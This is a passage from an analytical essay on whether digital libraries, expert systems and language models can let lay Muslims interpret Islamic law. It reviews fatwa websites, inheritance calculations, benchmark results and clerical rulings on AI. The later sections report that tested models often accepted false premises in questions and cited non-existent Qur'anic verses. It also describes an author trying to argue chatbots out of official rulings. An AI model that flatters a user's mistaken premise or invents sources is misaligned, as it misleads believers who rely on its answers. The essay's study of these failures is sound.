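The collections grew quickly. Schmidtke's *The Written Heritage of the Muslim World* puts al-Shamila at about 7,000 books, the Shia Online Library at 4,715 and Noor, a digital library from Qom, at 35,169. Al-Waqfiyya offers some ten million pages of published books. The Aga Khan Library's *Ahl al-Bayt Library online* describes another database of around 18,000 volumes in Arabic and Persian, on subjects from Qur'an commentary and law to the interpretation of dreams. Because some of these figures count books and others count volumes or pages, they can't reliably rank the collections. But each collection is far larger than the shelf of classics that Sardar hoped to fit on one disc.

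Sardar was right about access, and if anything too cautious, but it is less clear who gained most from it. Verkinderen (2020), in *Al-Maktaba al-Shamila*, reports that the program has millions of users in the Islamic world, but describes it as a research environment for Islamic scholars. Al-Shawkani argued that well-organised manuals made ijtihad easier for jurists, and full-text search probably does the same. Laymen can use it to check scholars, but scholars can use it too, and they usually know better what to look for.

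### Online fatwas and television preachers

Most people would rather ask a question than search 18,000 volumes, and by the late 1990s Muslims in North America could ring a free telephone line for a fatwa or write to one of several e-mail services. Mandaville noticed that al-Azhar's sheikhs were missing from the internet, while a young mullah in Alabama with a colourful website could become a prominent representative of Islam. Readers could not be sure whether advice came from a trained scholar or an amateur, such as an electrical engineer.

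Later sites such as IslamQA and AskImam let people ask questions anonymously from home. This drew questioners away from the local imam, but not necessarily from the ulema. Ebrahim Desai, who founded AskImam, was a seminary-trained mufti in South Africa, so people who wrote to him were still consulting a scholar. Šisler (2010), in *The Internet, New Media, and Islam*, examined AskImam and five other sites as part of a study of Muslims in Europe and the Arab world. He concluded that new media helped people to assert conformity with established religious institutions while also fragmenting authority. He thought well-researched case studies were still scarce and their results largely ambiguous.

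Some of the new voices had no religious training. Hamdeh (2020), in *Shaykh Google as Ḥāfiẓ al-Aṣr*, gives the example of Amr Khaled, an Egyptian television preacher with more than thirty million Facebook fans, who trained as an accountant. Prominent scholars, including Yusuf al-Qaradawi, questioned his qualifications. But Khaled fits Sardar's argument poorly, because he became popular by making religion easy to understand, not by searching the hadith and catching scholars in mistakes. His set resembles Oprah Winfrey's, and his style owes something to the American evangelist Billy Graham.

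The "classical argument", as Omran calls it, is that print and digital media fragmented the ulema's authority by giving ordinary Muslims the same books. He cites Gary Bunt, who has been publishing books on Islam and the internet since 2000, as one of its proponents. Omran gives more weight to schools, the state and the market. He points out that online authority depends partly on money, because a preacher or an institution can pay for advertising and a high place in search results. The ulema have therefore acquired competitors, but the competition involves more than knowing the texts or being able to look them up.

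This evidence doesn't show how much authority the ulema lost. Mandaville relied on interviews and Hamdeh on the writings of scholars, and neither asked a representative sample of Muslims whom they consult. Audience figures are a poor substitute, since someone may watch Khaled every week and still take a question about divorce to a mufti. A survey asking similar groups the same question in 1993 and 2022 would be better evidence than complaints about the internet.

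### Memory and the ulema's power

A more basic difficulty for Sardar is that the ulema's authority never rested on recall alone. Hamdeh uses "Traditionalists" for Sunni scholars who follow one of the legal schools and accept speculative theology and the Sufi orders. They still insist on the chain of teachers, partly because a student is supposed to absorb the teacher's manners and piety as well as the contents of the book, and a database supplies only the contents. The phrase in Hamdeh's title comes from Abd al-Fattah Abu Ghudda, a Syrian hadith scholar who died in 1997 and mockingly called the computer the greatest scholar of the age. His joke is very close to Sardar's "data bank" idea.

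Traditionalists also have practical objections. In one story, a man refused for several years to have his hair cut on Friday mornings because he had read a hadith against *halq*, shaving, before the Friday prayer. The word was actually *hilaq*, circles of people sitting in the mosque and getting in everyone's way. The two words look the same when written without vowels. A search engine would have found him the hadith faster but would not have corrected his misreading. Printed books contain misprints too, and the Saudi scholar Ismail al-Ansari remarked that people who avoid teachers to escape taqlid end up practising taqlid of the printer.

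Hamdeh warns against treating such objections as mere self-defence, although he also says lay access to scholarly texts without a teacher would be "catastrophic for the scholarly class". The scholars can be right about the risk of error and also worried about their position. They often compare themselves to doctors whose patients arrive with a diagnosis from the internet. The comparison is reasonable for a difficult question of inheritance but weaker for the kind of checking Barkatulla had in mind, because a layman can look up whether a hadith is in al-Bukhari's collection.

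Omran tells a story in which bandits stole the notes from al-Ghazali's studies. When he begged for them back, one robber asked how he could claim to know something that a thief could take from him. Al-Ghazali went home and spent three years memorising the notes. Yet his rules for ijtihad allow a jurist to look up a hadith, so he evidently valued memory without thinking that it made someone a jurist.

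The loss of jobs mattered at least as much. Before the modern state, according to Hamdeh, the madrasas chiefly trained men for government posts as judges, muftis, scribes and market inspectors. Most of these jobs disappeared when governments adopted European legal codes. Faculties of Islamic law now often take students whose grades were too low for medicine or engineering. The jobs were lost before the Qur'an was available on floppy disk, so it is hard to attribute more than part of the decline in scholars' authority to software.

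The scholars who warn against learning from a screen also post lectures on YouTube for students they will never meet, and some have fan pages, personal logos and professionally edited videos. Hamdeh finds this ironic but understandable, since a scholar who stayed offline would leave the audience to people like Khaled. The ulema made the same choice when they took up printing in the nineteenth century.

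### New readers and new interpretations

The evidence is weakest for Sardar's hope that access would lead ordinary Muslims to fresh readings of the Qur'an. Mandaville said only that the discs were "perhaps" the start of a new form of individual ijtihad. He also quoted the anthropologist Jon Anderson's warning against confusing new talk with "new people talking about old topics in new settings". Much of what people did with digital texts seems to fit the latter description.

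The clearest case of a layman's revolt against the legal schools spread through print. Muhammad Nasir al-Din al-Albani, a self-taught hadith scholar who died in 1999, was the most influential figure of the century among Salafis, who want to return to the practice of the earliest Muslims. He urged ordinary people to ask scholars for the text behind every ruling. Hamdeh credits much of his reach to a publishing house founded in Damascus in 1957, which issued his work in well-indexed editions. Al-Albani went past the jurists to the sources, as Sardar wanted, and some jurists found his conclusions shocking. But he was trying to recover the original practice, while Sardar wanted interpretations for changing circumstances. Hamdeh observes that feminists, progressives and Salafis all distrust the ulema. A searchable library is equally useful to all of them.

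People also disagree about whether debate improves when more people take part. Al-Faqih told Mandaville that online forums encouraged tolerance, because as soon as one person explained what Islam taught, others wrote in to correct the answer. Hamza Yusuf, an American Muslim teacher, blamed the appeal of the Islamic State partly on "stupid young boys" who had replaced years of study with internet searches. Both men were giving only their own impressions, and they could both be right about different forums.

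### Schleifer's case against the technology

Schleifer, in *Mass Communication and the Technicalization of Muslim Societies*, rejects the assumption, shared by all of these writers, that the text on the screen is the same text that used to be in the book. Schleifer, a Muslim television producer living in Cairo, argues that mass communication reaches a large, undifferentiated audience through technology that makes it impersonal, while the sacred is by definition personal and a matter of quality. Schleifer concludes that mass communication is "inescapably desacralizing", whatever the message and however good the intentions behind it.

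His best example is the mosque loudspeaker. An unamplified voice carries only a short way, so one group in a large mosque could study law while another recited the Qur'an and a third listened to hadith. A loudspeaker drowns out all but one group. He also points to newspapers, which print the names of God millions of times on paper that people will use to wrap fish. He contrasts the modern reader of the Qur'an, often self-taught and liable to heresy, with Afghans who had few printed copies until recent decades but knew much of the text by heart.

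The loudspeaker shows that a device can change worship without anyone intending it, but it does not establish a general law. Schleifer says that Muslim scribes before printing worked "invariably" for a heavenly reward, but some copyists ran shops in Baghdad and worked for money. He also praises Cairo's Qur'an radio station, which is clearly a form of mass communication. The Islamic Computing Centre's discs included a complete recitation as well as the text, so by his own principles he should have found them partly acceptable.

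Schleifer (2003) extended the argument to the internet and satellite television in *The Impact of Global Media upon Society*, a lecture he gave in Malaysia in 2001. He called digitalisation "the reduction of all meaning to number". This confuses how a machine stores a text with what the text means to a reader. A Qur'an on a disc is made of numbers in much the same sense that a manuscript is made of ink. His stronger point is that a religious text online competes for attention with entertainment and pornography, which a book in a mosque library did not.

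### Sardar on cyberspace in 1995

Two years after the compact-disc article, Sardar (1995) wrote about digital technology in a very different mood in *alt.civilizations.faq*, an essay for the journal *Futures*. He compared the settlement of cyberspace with the European conquest of the Americas, and expected multinational corporations to dominate cyberspace. He complained that CD-ROM encyclopaedias such as Microsoft's *Encarta* were repackaging the old belief in Western greatness for a new generation, and that Third World perspectives that scholars had fought to establish were vanishing again. He added that knowledge was "giving way to information and data".

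The two pieces are partly compatible, because in 1993 Sardar was thinking of discs that Muslims made for other Muslims, and in 1995 mainly of products from Western companies. But some of his later objections apply to any disc. He warned that once someone has stored a culture in digital form for anybody to explore from an armchair, the copy comes to seem more real than the original. His example was the Archive of the Indies in Seville, where technicians were scanning colonial records and users could remove the stains on screen. The same criticism seems to apply to a database of medieval law, separated from the teachers who used to explain it. The 2003 selection of his essays nevertheless reprinted the compact-disc forecast, still in the future tense.

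## Can a machine supply what interpretation requires?

An expert system is a program that applies specialists' knowledge, usually written as rules, to a user's question. Sardar describes the one he wanted on the disc in about a page, and his argument comes down to this:

1. Ijtihad requires mastery of the texts and methods in the ulema's list of conditions.
2. One compact disc can hold all the texts.
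3. An expert system can supply the scholars' skill in using them.
4. The user adds a personal understanding of Islam.
5. Ordinary educated Muslims can therefore practise ijtihad, and its gates reopen.

Sardar also expected that users could find contradictions in the classical rulings and see how jurists had bent the texts to please a caliph or a despot. A searchable library could do most of this by itself. Only his claim about ijtihad requires the expert system, and he is fairly cautious about it, saying that a fresh appreciation of the text would produce new interpretations "in some cases".

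### Could software meet the scholars' conditions?

Sardar blames the ulema's four conditions for ruining Muslim culture, so it is odd that he offers his software as a way to meet them. It makes sense as a tactic, since the ulema could hardly object to someone who met their own standard. But his version of the standard covers only knowledge, and jurists have often asked for more. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, cites the thirteenth-century scholar Ibn al-Salah, who required a mufti to be honest, upright and vigilant as well as learned. He thought nobody should rely on a person without these qualities, even one capable of ijtihad. On this view, someone could do everything Sardar hoped for and still be unfit to issue fatwas.

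Sardar might reply that he wanted Muslims to interpret for themselves, not to issue fatwas to other people. That is a good answer for a question about fasting, but less so for marriage or inheritance, where other people have to live with the result.

Storage was easier for a machine to supply than the other things interpretation requires. A CD-ROM could hold the plain text of roughly a thousand 300-page books, and al-Ghazali had already allowed jurists to look things up.

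The expert system is much harder to defend. Sardar says it would incorporate "the knowledge dimension of the ulema". If programmers write down the jurists' rulings, users will get the same rulings back, and they will be practising taqlid with a computer. Programmers could instead write down only the jurists' methods, such as how to weigh a hadith or draw an analogy, and leave the conclusions open. But the schools of law disagree about methods too, so somebody would have to choose between them before the user opened the program.

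A partial defence of using a machine is that a program built from rules can usually list the rules it applied. A user who disliked a ruling could then find the rule behind it, ask where it came from, and perhaps change it, which is more than a worshipper can normally do with a scholar's one-line answer.

### Dividing an estate

Inheritance is the most favourable case for Sardar, because the Qur'an assigns many heirs a fixed fraction. Suppose a woman dies and leaves a husband, a mother and two daughters. Under the eleventh and twelfth verses of the fourth chapter, the husband receives 1/4 (it would be 1/2 if she had no children), the mother 1/6, and the daughters 2/3 between them. The shares come to more than the whole estate:

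1/4 + 1/6 + 2/3 = 3/12 + 2/12 + 8/12 = 13/12

Sunni jurists solve this with *awl*, a proportional reduction. They keep the numerators and change the denominator to 13, so the shares become 3/13, 2/13 and 8/13. From an estate of $156,000, the husband would get $36,000, the mother $24,000 and the daughters $96,000.

A program can do this instantly, but the verses don't prescribe it. Sunni tradition credits the decision to the caliph Umar, who ruled from 634 to 644, and reports that the Prophet's cousin Ibn Abbas rejected it. Ibn Abbas would have paid the husband and mother in full and left the daughters the remainder, which is also the rule in Twelver Shia law. The husband would get $39,000, the mother $26,000 and the daughters $91,000. The arithmetic is just as easy, but it doesn't help in choosing between the two rules, which was the work of ijtihad.

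Programs of this kind already exist. Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026) took the correct answers for 12,500 inheritance cases in *MAWARITH* from an online calculator in which the user picks the surviving relatives from a menu. Two experts in Islamic studies then added explanations. The calculator is close to what Sardar had in mind, and it is reliable enough for researchers to test AI systems against its answers. But the dataset follows the majority opinion of the jurists, which fits the view of Barkatulla, the London software producer, that such tools were for rulings jurists had already "cooked".

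A better calculator could show both divisions and the reasons for each. The user would then see that a rule that looks like plain arithmetic began as a human decision, and Sardar would have been delighted. But the daughters receive more under awl, while the husband and mother receive more without it. No one member's private interpretation could settle the division, so the family would still need an agreement or a judge.

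### Language models with a library

Someone building Sardar's system today would probably start with a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers often add software that searches a text collection for passages related to the question and gives them to the model to base its answer on. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

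This closely resembles Sardar's design, with the collection doing the job of his disc and the model guiding the user through it. A model can also handle a question in the user's own words, whereas the user of an inheritance calculator has to fit the family into the menu's categories. The main difference is that the model learned patterns from its training text and nobody wrote its rules, so it can't reliably list the rules behind an answer. It can write an explanation, but Bouchekif and colleagues cite earlier work in which models chose the right answer for legally invalid reasons. The best defence of Sardar's expert system, that users could inspect its reasoning, therefore applies less well to a language model.

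The objection about reproducing the ulema's rulings also changes, because a model is more likely to repeat whoever published most online than the best scholars or a fair sample of them. Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicLegalBench*, discuss an earlier test, FiqhQA, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 56% of questions correctly for the Hanafi school but only 37% for the Maliki school. They think the gap probably comes from training data that leans towards certain fatwa websites, and they warn that relying on a single source of fatwas could create a "legal monoculture". Sardar complained that the ulema had frozen interpretation, and a popular model trained this way could freeze it again around a few websites.

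Giving a language model a library to consult helps only modestly. Bouchekif and colleagues tested two versions of Fanar, an Arabic language model, on 500 inheritance cases. The general version wrongly included relatives as heirs 937 times and wrongly excluded them 168 times. A version for Islamic questions, which retrieves rules from inheritance manuals and fatwas, wrongly included relatives 456 times but wrongly excluded them 285 times, and the overall score rose only from 33% to 37%. The two versions may differ in other ways, so retrieval might not explain the whole change. Still, finding the right rule is evidently a different skill from applying it together with the others.

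Some models made an error that would be familiar to any teacher of law. In this case, a person dies and leaves both parents and four half-sisters on the mother's side. The models gave the mother 1/3 and accurately quoted the Qur'an in support. This was wrong because the same verse goes on to reduce her share to 1/6 if the dead person had siblings, and on the majority view the half-sisters count for this purpose even though the father excludes them from inheriting.

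### How the models scored

Models have scored highest on inheritance law. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) compared seven models. OpenAI's o3 scored 93.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 90.6%. Both work through a problem in steps before answering. GPT-4.5, which does not, scored 74%, and Jais, Mistral and LLaMA scored below 50%.

Bouchekif and colleagues tested whether models also got the intermediate steps right. They gave six models 500 cases in Arabic and awarded marks for identifying the heirs, assigning the first shares, recognising whether the shares needed adjusting, and reaching the final division. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.1%. The other five, all with openly available weights, scored between 33% and 44%.

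Even the 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes partial credit. Gemini identified the heirs perfectly in only about 78% of cases, and a mistake there usually makes the later steps wrong too. The marking also looks generous. Bouchekif and colleagues say they count a share as correct if it falls within 0.1 of the right value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Taken literally, a model could give the husband, mother and daughters in the example above their original shares, distribute 13/12 of the estate, and still score 90%. Perhaps the tolerance was really a tenth of a percentage point, in which case the problem disappears.

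Scores are lower on Islamic law as a whole. Elmahjub and colleagues wrote 718 test items from 38 legal texts, which span 1,200 years and seven schools, four Sunni and three Shia. Nine models answered without access to any texts. The best was correct 67.65% of the time and hallucinated (invented or distorted something) 21.25% of the time. Several were correct less than 35% of the time.

The models did better on some tasks that a human expert would find harder, such as drawing an analogy to a new case, than on listing the exact conditions of a contract. Elmahjub and colleagues think fluent general reasoning hides a weak grasp of the texts. Errors may also be harder to spot in a vague analogy than in a list. In either case, a system with Sardar's library could look up the conditions, so the test relies more on memory than his design would.

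More worryingly, when the researchers put false assumptions into some of the questions, six of the nine models accepted them more than 40% of the time. The worst accepted 86%. Sardar wanted users to bring their own understanding of Islam to the software, but some users' understanding will be wrong. If the man who avoided Friday haircuts because he had misread a hadith had asked one of these models about it, the answer might have defended his misreading at length.

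References are a problem too. Bouchekif and colleagues mention earlier research in which LLaMA and ALLaM frequently cited Qur'anic verses that don't exist. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found invented citations much less common than missing or vague ones, such as "the Prophet said" with no book or hadith number. This fault is more serious here than in most subjects because hadith scholars built a discipline on asking who transmitted a report. It also leaves a layman unable to check the answer, and such checking was the most achievable part of Sardar's plan.

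The nine models that Elmahjub and colleagues tested date from February 2026 or earlier. OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 with newer models, which would probably do considerably better, especially on inheritance, where a program can check every answer. The scores are best treated as a minimum for what AI can now do, and an argument against Sardar that depends on them will soon be out of date.

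### Rulings against relying on AI

Egypt's most detailed official response depends partly on this kind of evidence. Grand Mufti Nazir ‘Ayyad, who heads Dar al-Ifta, the state's fatwa authority, issued the ruling *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء* on 22 September 2025 in answer to a man who often asked AI applications about religious law. ‘Ayyad considers using AI permissible in principle, but not relying on it for a fatwa. He argues that its answers may be wrong or contradictory and that it follows no sound method for deriving rulings. He adds that rulings based on custom must change when the custom does, and that no current application can take account of time, place and circumstances as well as a qualified person can.

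Most of these are complaints about how current systems perform, and better software could fix the problems. In *Resolving Family Issues*, an undated essay, ‘Ayyad objects that a machine, unlike a mufti, is not accountable for a ruling, which no improvement in software would change. He accepts that AI can find texts, summarise scholars' positions and help people work out what to ask. But a question about divorce may have years of unhappiness behind it, and he thinks the right response is sometimes reconciliation rather than a ruling. This is a sensible point about family disputes, though it also applies to the telephone and e-mail fatwa services that human muftis have run for decades.

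Other Egyptian officials have set similar limits. Middle East AI News' *Egypt’s Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* reports a separate ruling against relying independently on AI to interpret the Qur'an, a practice very close to what Sardar wanted people to do. According to Shorouk News' *أمين الأعلى للشئون الإسلامية* (2026), the secretary of Egypt's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs said on 1 December that AI tools are not an approved religious reference or a standard for judging Islamic law. This statement concerns the tools' official status, so it would hold even if all their answers were correct.

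Indonesian officials put more weight on teachers. Republika's *Kemenag* (2026) reports the religious affairs ministry's objection that AI has no teacher, no moral responsibility and no *sanad*, the chain of transmission behind a person's learning. In Layli's *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* (2026), ministry director Muchlis Hanafi says that speed often takes priority over depth online, and that anyone who needs a ruling must still go to the ulema. *MUI Canangkan Jihad Digital* (2026) reports that the country's council of ulema announced a "digital jihad" in July, which included a warning against studying religion with AI and without a teacher. Al-Tanukhi gave his students much the same advice about books in the eighth century.

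Not all clerics are so wary. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* describes leading Iranian clerics who openly accept AI as an aid in issuing fatwas. It also reports that an Egyptian minister of religious endowments had AI write a sermon and rated it eight out of ten. The cabinet's media centre then had to deny rumours that the government would replace the imams who write sermons.

### Chatbots from religious organisations

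In 2023, scholars of Nahdlatul Ulama, one of Indonesia's two largest Muslim organisations, decided that Muslims may ask AI about religion but must not treat the answers as guidance to follow. ANTARA reported that Hasan Nuri Hidayatullah, the official who announced the decision, accepted that AI might surpass human intelligence. But he said that nobody could yet guarantee its answers were true, and that they were biased because non-Muslims had developed it. The organisation therefore recommended building its own AI, with content from people with the authority to issue fatwas.

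Muhammadiyah, the other large organisation, launched something similar, called ChatHPT, in November 2026. HPT stands for the Indonesian name of its collected rulings. Anwar (2026), in *Muhammadiyah Luncurkan Chat HPT, Generasi Muda Bisa Akses Putusan Tarjih*, reports that the chatbot should make it easier for young people to find the organisation's religious decisions. It answers by referring to Muhammadiyah's official documents (Sumiyati, 2026, *Gak Kalah Canggih! Muhammadiyah Rilis ChatHPT*), but users may not treat the answers as official fatwas (Berita Harian, 2026, *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah*).

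ChatHPT has the two main parts of Sardar's design, a body of texts and a program to guide people through it, but its purpose is almost the opposite. It gives people easier access to what Muhammadiyah's scholars have already decided. That may well be useful, and limiting the documents should make a chatbot easier to check. But a user who wants to challenge those decisions will need other texts, and Muhammadiyah still lets only its scholars issue fatwas.

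### Arguing with a chatbot

General chatbots are harder for any religious body to control. Koru (2026), in *Does AI rebuild authority or dissolve it?*, asks what happens to religious authority if AI can read the law for each believer better than a cleric could. Turkey is a good place to study this because its state religious authority, the Diyanet, has a large bureaucracy to answer believers' questions about religious law. Koru found that Google searches for "caiz mi", Turkish for "is it religiously permitted?", rose from the mid-2000s and began to fall in the 2020s. Koru guesses that people are now asking chatbots. This is plausible, but the Google search graph can't show where people went instead, or whether they followed the advice.

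Koru describes two opposing predictions. The writers Dan Williams and Jerusalem Demsas expect language models to bring people back towards expert opinion, since a chatbot is less likely than a social media feed to turn someone against vaccines. The sociologist Zeynep Tüfekçi expects them to weaken institutions further. If Williams and Demsas are right, chatbots would mostly strengthen established scholars, even among people who never consult a scholar. Sardar's hopes fit better with Tüfekçi's prediction, although she sees weaker institutions as a danger.

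To test this, Koru tried to argue two chatbots out of the official answer to a religious question. This is a good experiment because a believer who dislikes a ruling will probably do the same. But two chatbots and one determined writer are a very small sample, and either result would need repeating with many questions and users. The test by Elmahjub and colleagues gives broader evidence that models often go along with a user's mistakes, though accepting a false assumption in a question is not quite the same as abandoning a ruling when a user argues against it.
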